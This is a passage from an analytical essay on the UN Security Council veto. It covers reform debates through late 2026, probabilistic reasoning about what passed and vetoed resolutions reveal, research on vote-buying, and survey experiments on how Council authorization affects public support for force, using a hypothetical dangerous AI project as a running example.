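The most serious argument for the veto is that it keeps the Council from starting a war with a great power. Without it, nine members could authorize an attack on China or the United States, and a regional crisis could become a nuclear war. The argument would be stronger if the Council had the troops its founders expected. Instead, it relies on governments to use their own, and those that fear nuclear retaliation would be unlikely to attack merely because they had permission. A vote could still do harm by encouraging a reckless coalition or by convincing the target that an attack was coming.

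The veto also excludes India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea, which have nuclear weapons. If its purpose were to avoid nuclear war, these states would have it too. Instead, it belongs to the victors of 1945, who can use it to block even measures that carry no risk of war.

Another argument for the veto is that decisions should depend on the states that have to carry them out. If China opposed an embargo on goods that it manufactures, the embargo would probably leak, and failing to enforce it would damage the Council's standing. The veto forces supporters of a measure to win over the most important participants first. This is a good reason to consult powerful states, but they do not need a veto to avoid being sent to war, because the Council cannot make any state supply troops.

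The states that matter also change with the subject. The most advanced machines for making computer chips come from the Netherlands, so an embargo on equipment for the AI project might depend more on the Dutch government, which has no veto, than on the French government, which has one. A rule that matched power to responsibility would give weight to whichever states a measure relied on and withdraw it from members that did not contribute.

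The third argument is that the veto restrains coercion. Five governments with different interests rarely agree to attack or impoverish a country, so the Council does this less often than it might if a simple majority could decide. Cai and colleagues note a view that Western powers tend to press for swift and forceful measures, and that more moderate approaches sometimes work better. To a small country that has seen several Western interventions, a Russian or Chinese veto may look like protection, whatever the motives behind it.

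However, this protection is certain only for the permanent members. Their allies can often count on it, and other states receive it only if one of the five happens to have a reason to help. The host of the AI project might escape sanctions because it sells oil to a permanent member, while a country with an equally dangerous project but no oil is sanctioned. Requiring twelve of fifteen votes would also restrain the Council and would protect all states on the same terms.

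The veto also restrains only the Council, not its permanent members. A permanent member can ignore the Council, use force, and then veto a demand that it stop, so that the veto protects coercion from restraint. Recent vetoes, for example, have blocked drafts to end the war that followed the February 2026 strikes on Iran, according to Global Issues' *UN Member States weigh latest Security Council veto, this time on Iran* (2026).

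These arguments would justify a narrower veto than the one in the Charter. A great power has a strong case for blocking force against itself and a weaker one for blocking sanctions that could not work without its help. It has little case for blocking inspections of an ally.

### Having to explain a veto

Some states have tried to persuade the permanent members to use the veto less. France and Mexico proposed that permanent members voluntarily refrain from using it in cases of mass atrocities. A group of small and medium-sized states then wrote a code of conduct whose signatories promise not to vote against a credible draft resolution to prevent or end such crimes. France and the United Kingdom, which had already stopped using the veto, supported these efforts, but the United States, China and Russia resisted them. A government that signed the code could still vote against a draft it disliked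 by saying that the draft was not "credible".

The General Assembly adopted a firmer rule on 26 April 2022, two months after Russia's veto over Ukraine. Resolution 76/262 requires the Assembly to meet and debate any veto within ten working days, without first voting on whether to do so. Liechtenstein led the initiative, and 83 states sponsored it, including the United States, the United Kingdom and France. The Assembly cannot override a veto, and the state that cast it has no legal duty to speak.

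The Assembly used the rule again on 1 October 2026, after China and Russia vetoed an American-backed draft on a panel of experts to monitor sanctions on Iran. According to Global Issues, China's delegate told the Assembly that his country had voted "to uphold a correct sense of right and wrong". He blamed the dispute on the American withdrawal from the 2015 nuclear agreement and on two rounds of strikes during negotiations. The European Union's delegate answered that no state should prevent the Council from functioning properly. The draft remained defeated, and the Assembly's president was to send the Council a summary of the debate.

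Harish told the Assembly later that month that permanent members had cast 331 vetoes on about 200 resolutions since 1945. In his view, the number cast since 2022 showed that the new rule had not deterred them. That evidence is weak because permanent members or their close partners were fighting wars in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran during those years, and there might have been even more vetoes without the rule. Its clearer benefit is that governments now state their reasons in public, so others can compare them with the reasons the same governments gave before. In Pettit's terms, other states have gained a chance to contest the veto but still have no control over it.

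### The state of reform in late 2026

Governments have held 17 rounds of negotiations on the Council's size, membership and veto under a process that the Assembly set up in 2008, but they have not agreed even on a text to negotiate from. India blames Uniting for Consensus, an Italian-led group that includes Pakistan. According to IANS's *India decries 'disguised, de facto veto' preventing UNSC reform advancing* (2026), Harish accused the group of turning a demand for consensus into a veto of its own, although the 2008 decision requires only the widest possible political acceptance. The group opposes new permanent seats and would add elected ones instead, which would also keep its members' regional rivals from gaining a lasting advantage.

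The African states have held the same position since 2005. They want at least two permanent seats and five elected ones, two more than they have now. They would prefer to abolish the veto, but insist that new permanent members should have it for as long as it exists. Nigeria repeated the demand in September 2026 and hopes to fill one of the seats, but Africa's governments have not settled which countries would fill them.

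India wants a permanent seat for itself and supports the African position on the veto. In June 2026 it said that adding only elected seats would be "bordering on failure", according to IANS's *India rejects proposal to expand only non-permanent UNSC membership* (2026). It also rejects a compromise that would deny new permanent members the veto, because this would create a second class of permanent member.

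Meeting the African and Indian demand would address the objection about missing regions, but it would make voting power more unequal. If the Council added two African members with vetoes, kept ten elected members and raised the required majority to ten votes out of seventeen, the elected members' joint share of power on the Shapley–Shubik index would fall from 1.9 percent to about 0.2 percent. Each new veto would also let one more state block a resolution. New permanent seats without vetoes would avoid both problems, but they would leave Africa with a lower rank than Europe.

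The permanent members disagree about how to enlarge the Council. Russia wants more African and Asian members and no more Western ones, according to the Izvestia article *Масса вето* (Севрюк и Костина, 2026). Britain and France have long supported permanent seats for Brazil, Germany, India and Japan, as well as for Africa. China campaigned against a Japanese seat in 2005, when such a plan last came close to a vote. In September 2026 the BRICS group, which includes China, Russia and India, called for more representation for developing countries, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *Security Council Reform is More Than Necessary* (2026) notes. The United States said in 2024 that it would support two permanent African seats without vetoes, but that was under President Biden.

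Izvestia's headline in September referred to first agreements by the end of the year, with meetings due in December, but in late October India was still asking for talks on a text to begin. Because all five permanent members must ratify any amendment, each can endorse reform in general while another blocks the version it dislikes. Russia can support Africa's claim knowing that many Western governments want Germany and Japan included. Those governments, in turn, know that Russia and China will refuse Germany and Japan, and can support them anyway.

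## Approval and refusal: what a passed and a blocked resolution each show

If the Security Council orders a dangerous project to shut down, outsiders learn that at least nine governments supported the order and that none of the five permanent members chose to block it. They may learn only that one government objected if a veto defeats the draft, because any permanent member can block a resolution alone.

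The permanent members' privileges therefore affect approvals and refusals differently. One permanent member with a selfish motive can block a resolution, but a mistaken approval requires several governments with different interests to make the same error or be paid to vote alike. The more independently they judge, the less likely such an approval is.

### How much five votes prove

Suppose each permanent member looks into the project and votes yes with probability 0.8 if the threat is real and 0.3 if it is not. A yes vote is then about 2.7 times as likely when the threat is real, so each one multiplies the odds of a real threat by that factor. If all five members judge independently and vote yes, the odds are multiplied by (0.8/0.3)⁵, or about 135. An observer who first gave the threat a one in ten chance of being real would then be about 94 percent sure of it.

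If the five vote as two blocs, each with a single shared judgment, their unanimity provides only as much evidence as two independent votes. It multiplies the odds by about 7, so the same observer ends up at 44 percent and still thinks the project is probably harmless.

The United States and the United Kingdom usually vote together, and Russia joined China in more than three-quarters of China's vetoes, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Voting alike does not prove that governments copy each other, since good evidence should lead them to the same answer. But honest governments can share a mistake if they rely on the same inspectors or intelligence. In November 2002 all fifteen members voted for resolution 1441, which described Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a threat. After the invasion, American investigators found no stockpiles.

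A refusal is much weaker evidence. With the same probabilities and independent judgments, at least one of the five objects 67 percent of the time when the threat is real and nearly always when it is not. An observer who knows only that the five failed to agree should therefore lower the odds of a real threat by only about a third.

An observer who can see the individual votes learns more than one who sees only the outcome. Four independent yes votes multiply the odds of a threat by about 51, and one independent no divides them by 3.5, leaving them 14 times higher. If the objector is the host's ally and would have voted no either way, its veto barely changes the odds, which stay almost 51 times higher. A vetoed draft can therefore be good evidence of a threat even though it has no legal force.

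The probabilities are invented, and the model treats every vote as a judgment about the threat, whereas governments vote on the proposed measure. A government might believe the project is dangerous and still oppose bombing it, so a veto of air strikes is weaker evidence about the danger than a veto of inspections. An abstention is even harder to interpret, because it may mean doubt, indifference or a favour to the sponsor.

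### Paying for votes

If a government would vote yes in exchange for money whether or not the threat was real, its vote is no evidence of the threat. With one such government among the five, a unanimous yes vote multiplies the odds that the threat is real by 51 instead of 135. With two, it multiplies them by 19.

Most of the research on such payments concerns the elected members. Kuziemko and Werker (2006), in *How Much Is a Seat on the Security Council Worth?*, compared the American aid developing countries received in years when they held a seat with their aid in other years, from 1946 to 2001. After accounting for worldwide and regional trends and for lasting differences between countries, they found that countries received 59 percent more aid while they held a seat.

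They then sorted the years by how many New York Times articles mentioned the Council. In the third with the fewest articles, members received essentially no extra aid, but in the third with the most, they received nearly 170 percent more. Countries campaign for seats years ahead, so they could hardly have arranged to serve during a crisis. Aid rose in the year a country was elected and fell back soon after it left the Council. This counts against the innocent explanation that a seat draws attention to a poor country's needs, since those needs do not disappear when the term ends.

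The timing is more persuasive than the averages. The 59 percent figure is statistically significant only by a loose standard, and the study's estimate of an 8 percent rise in aid from UN agencies could easily be due to chance.

Kuziemko and Werker examined which countries sat on the Council but not how they voted. Dreher, Lang and colleagues (2021), in *Bilateral or Multilateral?*, collected 36,550 individual votes on 2,530 drafts between 1946 and 2015. When an elected member voted with the United States on every draft in a year, its American aid was about 42 percent higher than when it was off the Council, and its loans from the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank were each about 51 percent larger. Members that disagreed even once received no clear increase. The pattern held when the researchers accounted for how closely each country sided with the United States in the General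 Assembly.

They also found that the United States gave its own aid to friendly governments, while less friendly ones received money from the two lending institutions, where American voters were less likely to notice it. American aid to Tanzania, which they class as friendly, rose from $38 million to $116 million when the country joined the Council in 1975. Guinea, which usually opposed the United States in the Assembly, received $145 million more from the World Bank in the year it won its seat, and later voted for resolution 1441.

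Neither study can identify a vote that money changed. Some governments may have been rewarded for votes they would have cast anyway. Both studies also left out the permanent members as recipients, so the results apply mainly to efforts to win the nine votes a resolution needs. They are still a reason to give a large majority less weight when the resolution's sponsor is also the voters' main source of aid.

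### The Kuwait vote of 1990

Resolution 678, which authorized force to drive Iraq out of Kuwait, is the best-documented case of such bargaining. James Baker, the American secretary of state, wanted a large majority because a divided vote would help Saddam Hussein present himself as a victim. Baker (1995), in *All Necessary Means*, recalls visiting twelve countries in eighteen days of travel and describes "cajoling, extracting, threatening, and occasionally buying votes".

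Some of the bargaining was over other resolutions. Colombia, Cuba, Malaysia and Yemen had threatened to delay the vote by pressing for action on a draft about the Palestinians first. According to the Washington Institute's *Negotiating in "Good Faith"* (1990), the Americans promised to negotiate on that draft later. The institute called the American vote that December for a resolution criticizing Israel the "first payoff".

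China could have vetoed Resolution 678, which authorized force against Iraq, but it abstained. *Security Council Resolution 678 and Persian Gulf Decision Making* (Weston, 1991) reports that the World Bank approved a $114 million loan to China five days later. An American congressman quoted by Dreher and colleagues put the loan at $140 million and said that the administration had unblocked it immediately after the vote. Weston suggests that if pressure made the abstention involuntary, it might count as a veto and make the resolution illegal. This argument would be hard to sustain, because the practice on abstentions depends on how a member votes, not why. Yemen and Cuba voted against the resolution, and the United States cut its aid to Yemen.

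The bargaining casts doubt on only some of what the Council decided about Kuwait. The Council condemned the invasion on the day it happened, by fourteen votes to none, and a week later unanimously declared Iraq's annexation of Kuwait void, three months before Baker's tour began. By November, members agreed that Iraq had broken the peace but disagreed about whether to go to war before giving sanctions more time to work. Because of the bargaining, the twelve votes in favour are weaker evidence of support for going to war then than they appear.

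### Approvals that members cannot withdraw

After resolution 678 passed, the same four elected members pressed for negotiations with Iraq. Thomas Pickering, the American ambassador, recounts in ADST's oral history *The 1991 Iraq War* (2015) that he told would-be mediators and the UN Secretary-General that they could offer nothing outside the Council's resolutions. The Council could have changed the terms only if the United States agreed.

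In a 1993 article, *The Legitimacy of the Collective Authority of the Security Council*, the legal scholar David Caron used the term "reverse veto" for a permanent member's power to stop the Council from ending a measure it has already adopted. The Council imposed its trade embargo on Iraq in August 1990 without an expiry date. By the late 1990s France, Russia and China wanted to ease the embargo, but it lasted until after the Americans and British overthrew Saddam Hussein in 2003.

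A resolution's original majority is evidence of what governments thought when they voted. Years later, the measure may remain in force because a single permanent member still wants it and can veto its repeal. Caron proposed that the Council include an easier voting rule for ending a measure in the resolution that creates it. An expiry date has a similar effect.

In Libya, the reverse veto protected a reading of the mandate that some Council members had not expected. The resolution of March 2011 authorized "all necessary measures" to protect civilians and ruled out a foreign occupation force. Russia and China, which had abstained, soon objected to how NATO used the authorization in its air campaign. They could not withdraw it, because France, the United Kingdom and the United States were taking part in the campaign and each could have vetoed a resolution to end it early. The campaign continued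 until rebels had overthrown and killed Muammar Gaddafi in October, and the Council ended the authorization a week later.

The intervening governments argued that civilians would be in danger as long as Gaddafi held power, and the text of the resolution did not rule out a change of government. Russia and China could have insisted on tighter wording or an expiry date in exchange for abstaining. But the states that benefited from the vague wording could also stop the Council from correcting it.

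In October 2011, Russia and China vetoed a draft resolution condemning the Syrian government's attacks on protesters. The draft did not authorize force, but Russia's ambassador said that the Council could not consider Syria apart from what had happened in Libya. Given his explanation, the veto is better evidence of distrust of NATO than of doubt about the killing in Syria. Governments that cannot withdraw their approval later have a reason to vote against even measures they might otherwise accept.

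### The Iran snapback

The negotiators of the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran tried to avoid this problem. Between 2006 and 2010 the Council had adopted six resolutions on Iran's nuclear programme, and Russia and China voted for all of them. The agreement required the Council to lift the resulting sanctions. Western governments feared that if Iran broke its promises, Russia or China would veto any attempt to reimpose them.

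Resolution 2231, which the Council adopted unanimously in July 2015, changed the question members would vote on from whether to restore sanctions on Iran to whether to continue sanctions relief. A party to the nuclear agreement could notify the Council that Iran was in serious breach. After 30 days the old sanctions would come back into force unless the Council adopted a resolution to continue the relief, and any permanent member could veto that resolution. This procedure became known as the snapback. It is an exception to the rule that a veto can only stop coercion, because all fifteen members had agreed in advance that a single permanent member could use its veto to restore sanctions.

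France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the procedure in late August 2025. On 19 September, a draft to continue the sanctions relief won four votes, from Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia, as Mishra (2025) reported in *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief*. Nine members, six of them elected, voted against it, while Guyana and South Korea abstained. A second attempt a week later failed by the same margin, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The Western members did not need their vetoes to defeat either draft, so the procedure's bias in favour of sanctions cannot explain the outcome.

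RFE/RL (2025) reported that Russia's delegate nevertheless denied that any snapback had taken place or ever would. The Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) set out one legal objection, that the three European governments had skipped a 35-day process for settling disputes under the agreement. According to a United Nations transcript, the United Kingdom replied that the three governments had followed resolution 2231 in full and that six resolutions were back in force.

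The snapback restored the sanctions but did not ensure that the Council would administer them. The committee that oversees them has no fixed term, so it was restored along with the resolutions. A year later it still had no chair, and nobody had appointed its panel of experts, according to The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026). Russia and China could not veto the subject's inclusion on the agenda, because that is a procedural matter. In June 2026 they lost such a vote by eleven to two, according to a United Nations meeting record. But the panel's mandate was due to expire on 26 September, and extending it required a resolution, which either country could veto.

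On 17 September 2026, Russia and China vetoed an American draft to extend the mandate. The draft received eleven votes, with Pakistan and Somalia abstaining. According to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026), Russia argued that resolution 2231 had expired in October 2025 and that the Council had no business discussing the issue. The United States accused both countries of stifling reports that would implicate them. The snapback failed the test that Behnam Ben Taleblu, an analyst who supports pressure on Iran, had set a year earlier, when he told RFE/RL he would judge it by whether Western governments could recreate the panel.

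These vetoes provide almost no evidence about what Iran is doing in its nuclear facilities. Russia and China disputed whether the sanctions exist, and a panel of experts would have investigated who was breaking them. The restored sanctions are also old evidence of danger. The Council last approved them on their merits in 2010, and the 2025 votes showed only that most members did not want to extend the sanctions relief.

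### What the veto record contains

The Council on Foreign Relations counts 162 vetoes by Russia, including the Soviet Union, and 95 by the United States as of August 2026. If India's count of 331 vetoes in all follows the same rules, China, France and the United Kingdom together cast a little over 70. France and the United Kingdom have not vetoed a resolution since 1989, so letting one pass today is weak evidence that they approve of it. A yes vote from either is stronger evidence, because it could have abstained instead.

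Vetoes block a small share of the drafts that the Security Council votes on. Of the drafts that Dreher and colleagues collected up to 2015, 89 percent passed, 9 percent were vetoed and under 2 percent failed to win enough votes. But diplomats often drop a draft when they expect it to fail, so these figures leave out measures that the threat of a veto prevented. They may also include some drafts that sponsors put forward only to embarrass an opponent.

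On 30 October 2026, two draft resolutions on Western Sahara failed for different reasons. Morocco annexed most of this former Spanish colony in the 1970s, despite resistance from the Polisario Front independence movement. Russia vetoed the American draft, which would have endorsed autonomy under Moroccan sovereignty and ended the UN's peacekeeping mission. Russia's own draft, which would have extended the mission for a year, received too few votes to pass, with three in favour, one against and eleven abstentions, as Lederer (2026) reported in *Rival US and Russia resolutions on disputed Western Sahara are defeated*.

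Russia's veto shows that one powerful government rejected the American terms. It is more informative than an automatic objection would be, because a year earlier Russia had let through a milder text that also favoured Morocco. The other result shows that twelve members, including at least seven elected ones, were unwilling to vote for a simple extension, so the veto cannot explain that result.

Both drafts failed, so the peacekeepers' mandate expired the next day, an outcome neither had proposed. An expiry date limits the reverse veto, but it also lets one permanent member end a mission that most of the Council might want to keep. If sanctions on the project's host had an expiry date, the host would need the support of only one permanent member to outlast them.

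Two votes on Gaza show that the number of supporters may matter little. On 18 September 2025, fourteen members voted for a draft demanding an immediate ceasefire and the lifting of restrictions on aid, but the United States vetoed it. On 17 November, the Council adopted an American draft by thirteen votes to none. It endorsed President Trump's peace plan, welcomed a "Board of Peace" to oversee Gaza's administration and authorized an international force until the end of 2027. Russia and China criticized the text but abstained, citing support for it from Arab governments and the Palestinian Authority.

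The November resolution received one vote fewer than the September draft, but it passed because no permanent member objected strongly enough to veto it. The plan's supporters can fairly cite this, but it does not prove that governments preferred the plan to the earlier ceasefire, since the Council never had a free choice between the two.

### What selective coverage does to a resolution that passes

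Because vetoes mostly shield the permanent members and their friends, the states that face Council sanctions are disproportionately those without a protector. A sanctioned government may be right that equally dangerous states escape sanctions, but that does not make it harmless, and the remedy is to sanction those other states as well.

Favouritism affects how far to trust the Council in a doubtful case, as it does with the police. Suppose that permanent members lose little by voting against a state with no friends, and approve action with probability 0.9 when the threat is real and 0.6 when it is not. Even if all five judge independently, their unanimity multiplies the odds that the threat is real by less than 8, hardly more than the two blocs achieved. An ally of the target state might vote against it with probability 0.2 if the threat were real and 0.01 if it were not, so that one vote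 would multiply the odds by 20. Russia's and China's votes for sanctions on Iran before 2010 were evidence of this stronger kind, because both had close ties with Iran and reasons to protect it.

Where a permanent member would veto any resolution against a state, the absence of one is no evidence that the state is safe. An AI project in a permanent member's territory could be more dangerous than one in a state the Council has targeted, and never appear in a resolution. A list of the Council's targets is therefore a poor guide to where the greatest dangers lie, even if every state on it belongs there.

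Selective coverage does the most damage when a measure works only if it covers everyone. An arms embargo on one side of a civil war can prolong the killing if the other side keeps its supplier. If the Council shut down the host's project while a permanent member continued the same research, the danger might only move elsewhere, and the permanent member would have lost a competitor. The Council's members could be right that the project was a threat and still harm the host without making anyone safer.

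## Acceptance: evidence on whether authorization changes opinion and behaviour

Governments that plan to use force often work hard to win the Security Council's approval, even when they are strong enough to act without it. *Cueing Foreign Elite Consensus or Divisions* (Mikulaschek 2017) reports that international organizations authorized 8 percent of American uses of force abroad during the Cold War and 32 percent between 1989 and 1998. Part of this rise is probably because the end of Soviet obstruction made approval easier to get. But sponsors also seek more than the nine votes they need. Between 1989 and 2014, the Council adopted 89 percent of its resolutions unanimously.

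This effort makes sense if a vote changes what other people think or do. A vote could create sociological legitimacy, the belief that an act or institution is rightful. But people might also respond to it because they fear how other states will react, or because they treat the vote as advice.

### Four explanations

In his classic 1966 account of collective legitimization, the political scientist Inis Claude called the Council a "dispenser of legitimacy" (cited in Binder and Heupel 2015, *The Legitimacy of the UN Security Council*). States want other states to approve of what they do, and they can get that approval at the UN. Claude saw this process as more political than legal, so the size of a majority may matter as well as whether the resolution passes.

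Hurd traces the Council's influence to its symbolic power, which depends on governments believing the Council is legitimate. Where that belief is common, states compete to have the Council's name attached to their policies and defer to its decisions without being forced to.

Erik Voeten argued in 2005 that governments can have reason to respect the Council's decisions even if they don't think it is fair. After the Cold War, no single country could restrain the United States, and a group could do so only if its members agreed on when the Americans had gone too far. A Council vote gives them a shared test for this. Under what Voeten calls an elite pact, governments tolerate force that the Council has authorized and resist force that it has not, because each expects the others to do the same.

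The remaining explanation is that the Council offers a second opinion. People know that their own leader may be exaggerating when calling for war. Thompson, in *Coercion Through IOs*, argues that because the Council's members have such different interests, its involvement informs foreign leaders and publics about a coercing state's intentions and the likely consequences.

All four accounts imply that a passed resolution helps. They differ more over what happens without one:

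| Explanation | The resolution passes | A veto defeats it | Nobody seeks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collective approval (Claude) | Support rises, and rises more with a larger majority | Some support survives if most members voted yes | Support is lower, because there is no approval to point to |
| Symbolic power (Hurd) | Support rises among people who believe in the Council | Support falls among those people, whoever cast the veto | Support falls among them, perhaps further, because the state ignored the Council |
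| Elite pact (Voeten) | Other governments cooperate or stand aside | They resist, because the state has crossed the agreed line | They resist for the same reason |
| Second opinion | Support rises, especially if the sponsor's rivals agree | Little changes after a rival's veto, but support falls after an ally's | Support falls, because the sponsor seems to have expected a refusal |

If Russia vetoed an American plan to bomb the dangerous project, for example, the second-opinion account implies that the public would hardly react, while Voeten's implies that other governments would resist the attack. A simpler view, that people support whatever is lawful, implies that it should make no difference who cast the veto, since the attack would be unauthorized either way.

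### American opinion

American presidents usually become more popular when a military confrontation begins. *The United Nations Security Council and the Rally ’Round the Flag Effect* (Chapman and Reiter 2004) measured this gain in every militarized dispute between the United States and another country from 1945 to 2001. When the Council supported the American action, the president's approval rating rose by up to nine points more than it otherwise would have. Support from regional organizations had no significant effect.

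The comparison accounts for many other influences, but it cannot rule out that the Council tends to support wars that would have been popular anyway, such as the war to free Kuwait. *Unpacking the Cues* (Grieco, Matsumura and Tago, 2020) reports that a similar study of British opinion from 1948 to 2001 found no such effect. *Audience Beliefs and International Organization Legitimacy* (Chapman, 2009) provides the best evidence in the American data for the second-opinion account. It found larger gains when the approving members usually voted differently from the United States.

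Experiments avoid the problem of popular wars because researchers decide at random what each person reads about the Council. In *Let's Get a Second Opinion*, Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues (2011) asked Americans about a hypothetical intervention in East Timor. International backing raised support, especially among people who valued international institutions and people who lacked confidence in the president. The second result is as one would expect, since people who trust the president have less need of a second opinion. But the researchers presented the backing of the Council and of NATO together, so it is unclear which of the two persuaded people. In a later survey about a safe zone in Syria, Grieco, Matsumura and Tago found that the effect of international backing did not rise or fall steadily with people's confidence in President Trump.

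Mikulaschek compared different kinds of Council vote. He recruited 3,824 American adults online and gave them two scenarios, one about a country invading its neighbour and one about a genocide. Some read that the Council had unanimously authorized American military action. Others read that the Council had authorized the action over the objections of three small states near the attacked country, that Russia had vetoed authorization, or that the Council had refused to authorize it because most countries were opposed.

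After a unanimous vote, 75 percent favoured fighting the invader. Support was 65 percent after the divided vote, about 62 percent after the Russian veto and 54 percent when most countries were opposed. In the genocide scenario, the corresponding figures were 85, 79, 76 and 74 percent.

Support for an attack differed by only about three points between the divided vote and the veto, even though the attack would have been lawful only after the divided vote. Agreement among governments apparently mattered more to these Americans than whether the attack was lawful. But the divided vote was unusually damaging because the objectors were the attacked country's neighbours. An authorization opposed only by distant states might win more support.

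Whether the Council authorizes a war may matter more when the war goes badly. Mikulaschek also asked whether people would blame the American government if the fighting was longer and costlier than expected. Twenty percent would after a unanimous vote, 26 percent after the divided vote, 34 percent after the veto and 44 percent after broad opposition. A government that expects a difficult war therefore has a selfish reason to want even a contested authorization.

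People who completely trusted the Council's judgment were 45 percentage points more likely to support the war after a unanimous vote than after broad opposition. The 13 percent who did not trust it at all hardly reacted to the votes. This pattern fits Hurd's account, but it also fits the second-opinion account, since few people take advice from a source they distrust.

Mikulaschek's analysis of people's reasons somewhat supports the second-opinion explanation. Unanimity led people to expect more help from other countries, a better balance of costs and benefits, and a firmer legal position than the divided vote did. He found no evidence that unanimity worked by changing their view of whether the war was moral.

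Such experiments matter little unless people hear about Council votes, so Mikulaschek examined 463 articles from the day NATO began bombing Libya in 2011. Of the newspapers that carried them, 88 percent mentioned the Council's authorization and 44 percent mentioned that the vote was not unanimous, although no member voted against the resolution.

### Vetoes seen from Japan

The most direct evidence on vetoes comes from Japan, an American ally with a strongly anti-war public. *An 'A' for Effort* (Tago and Ikeda 2013) reports an experiment in which about 2,000 people read about American operations against pirates or against a dictator who was massacring protesters. According to Tago's summary in *Ignore the vetoes, and forget about Coalitions of the Willing* (2015), support was about the same when Russia or China vetoed the resolution as when the Council passed it, but it fell when the United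 States withdrew its draft. Tago concludes that foreign publics give the United States credit for trying.

In *Negative surprise in UN Security Council authorization*, Matsumura and Tago (2019) tested whether it matters which country casts the veto. In September 2014 they presented a story about a dictator to 2,149 people. In every version, the United States went to war with strong support at home.

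| What happened to the American draft | Supported the American attack | Supported sending Japanese forces |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted with full support | 52% | 38% |
| Vetoed by Russia | 51% | 35% |
| Vetoed by China | 48% | 30% |
| Vetoed by the United Kingdom | 41% | 25% |
| Vetoed by France | 38% | 23% |
| Withdrawn by the United States | 36% | 23% |

The second-opinion account explains this pattern better than respect for the law does. The Council failed to authorize force in five of the six versions, so respect for the law alone cannot explain why support in those five ranged from 36 to 51 percent. Russia and China often oppose the United States, so people learned little from their vetoes, while a French or British veto suggested that something was wrong with the plan.

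However, people did not seem to learn what that account predicts. In a second experiment in January 2018, with 1,257 people, a French veto or a withdrawn draft did little to change estimates of the war's cost, length or casualties. These outcomes did change views on whether the war was legal and legitimate, and whether it served international society or American interests. People therefore seem to have treated an ally's veto as evidence about American motives and whether the war was rightful. The result on legality is less secure, because an earlier survey that Tago describes found that authorization changed views of legitimacy but not of legality.

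Some people in the second experiment were also reminded that China and Russia rarely approve such resolutions. The reminder did not increase support, which seems to count against Chapman's finding that approval from unlikely supporters is worth more. But the comparison group had also read that the whole Council supported the draft, so they may already have taken the Chinese and Russian votes into account.

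Authorization raised support even among people who generally reject war. Among those who said they could never or almost never accept military force, 43 to 45 percent supported the attack if the Council had authorized it, compared with 18 to 22 percent after a French veto or a withdrawal.

The idea that the United States gets credit for trying to obtain authorization is less secure than the finding about allies. In Matsumura and Tago's design, the vetoed drafts had majority support and the withdrawn draft did not, so people may have reacted more to the lack of a majority than to the lack of effort. A withdrawn draft also differs from no draft at all. Neither Japanese study tested an attack launched without asking the Council, such as the US attack on Iran in February 2026.

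The Russian veto reduced support by 13 points among Americans in Mikulaschek's invasion scenario, but by only one point in Japan. This gap may not reflect a difference between the two publics, because the studies described different crises and presented the veto differently. In the Japanese study the vetoes blocked a majority, while the Americans read only that Russia had objected.

### NATO, the Arab League and the Netherlands

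If people care about approval from countries like their own, NATO's approval may sway them more than the Council's. Chu (2025), in *Social Cues*, argues that institutions legitimize humanitarian wars by telling people what their own group considers acceptable. In Chu's experiments, NATO's approval raised American support for intervention even when the Council had already agreed, but the Council's approval added little once NATO had agreed. Japanese respondents reacted to NATO in much the same way, although Japan is not a member. British members of parliament preferred an intervention approved by NATO but not the Council to one approved by the Council but not NATO.

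These results are hard to reconcile with Chapman and Reiter's finding that regional organizations had no effect, although most of the disputes they studied predate NATO's interventions in humanitarian crises. The results also suggest that the Council's unique legal power does not give it unique influence over public opinion in liberal democracies. If a coalition wanted to bomb the project and faced a Russian veto, NATO's support might satisfy much of the coalition's own public, as it did over Kosovo, but would not make the attack any more lawful.

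Security Council authorization would probably change public opinion less elsewhere than in Britain. Neither NATO nor the Council had much influence on the Egyptians Chu surveyed, who responded more to the Arab League.

A Dutch experiment found a larger role for the Council and for law. *What drives support for armed humanitarian intervention* (Mazepus 2024) surveyed more than 1,500 people about using force to stop mass atrocities. Council authorization affected their support more than whether the intervention had an 80 or a 20 percent chance of success. This is evidence against the idea that people value the Council mainly as a guide to whether an intervention will succeed. Respect for the law may not fully explain the effect, since authorization may also have reassured respondents about the intervening states' motives.

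These experiments all concern crises in which someone is already attacking, killing or robbing others. The project has not harmed anyone, so ordinary people would find it harder to judge the danger for themselves. They might rely on the Council more than these respondents did, or doubt that force was justified at all. Most respondents also live in rich democracies, and *Public opinion and international organizations* (Dellmuth and Tallberg, 2025) calls for more research outside the West.

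### What governments say and do

Governments' behaviour is a more demanding test than a survey, because governments have to give something up to cooperate. Matsumura and Tago cite Turkey, which let the American-led coalition use its territory against Iraq in 1991, after the Council had authorized force, but refused in 2003, when the Council had not. This difference fits all four explanations, but it could also be due to Iraq having annexed a neighbour before the first war and not before the second.

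Binder and Heupel studied governments' beliefs about the Council through their statements in the General Assembly's annual debates on the Council's report. They coded seven debates, taking every third year from 1991 to 2009. Speakers from 117 states took part. The researchers counted 1,531 statements that judged the Council's procedures, performance or respect for the legal limits on its power. To keep long speeches from dominating, they counted at most one positive and one negative statement per speaker on each of twelve topics.

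Of these statements, 73 percent were negative. Procedure accounted for 65 percent of the criticism, performance for 24 percent and legal overreach for 11 percent. Speakers complained about secrecy twice as often as about domination by the great powers, a category that includes the veto. Complaints about secrecy had a better chance of succeeding, because the Council can open its meetings without amending the Charter, so speakers may have minded the veto no less.

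Binder and Heupel think these results are awkward for Claude and Hurd, since it is unclear why states would want approval from a body they regard so poorly. But a litigant can complain that a court is secretive and still accept its judgment, and a government that demands a larger role in the Council's decisions evidently thinks those decisions matter. The debates also invite criticism, because satisfied speakers have little reason to say so.

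The results also fit poorly with Voeten's account. If governments valued the Council as a limit on American power, one might expect them to praise it for restraining the great powers or blame it for failing to. No statements contained such praise, and only three contained such criticism. The pact could still work without anyone mentioning it, since diplomats may prefer not to tell the United States that they are coordinating against it. The share of positive statements was highest, at 36 percent, in the 2003 debate, months after the United States had invaded Iraq without the Council's approval, and fell to 19 percent in 2006. Governments may briefly have thought better of the Council because it had withheld its approval, but one debate is too little evidence to establish this.

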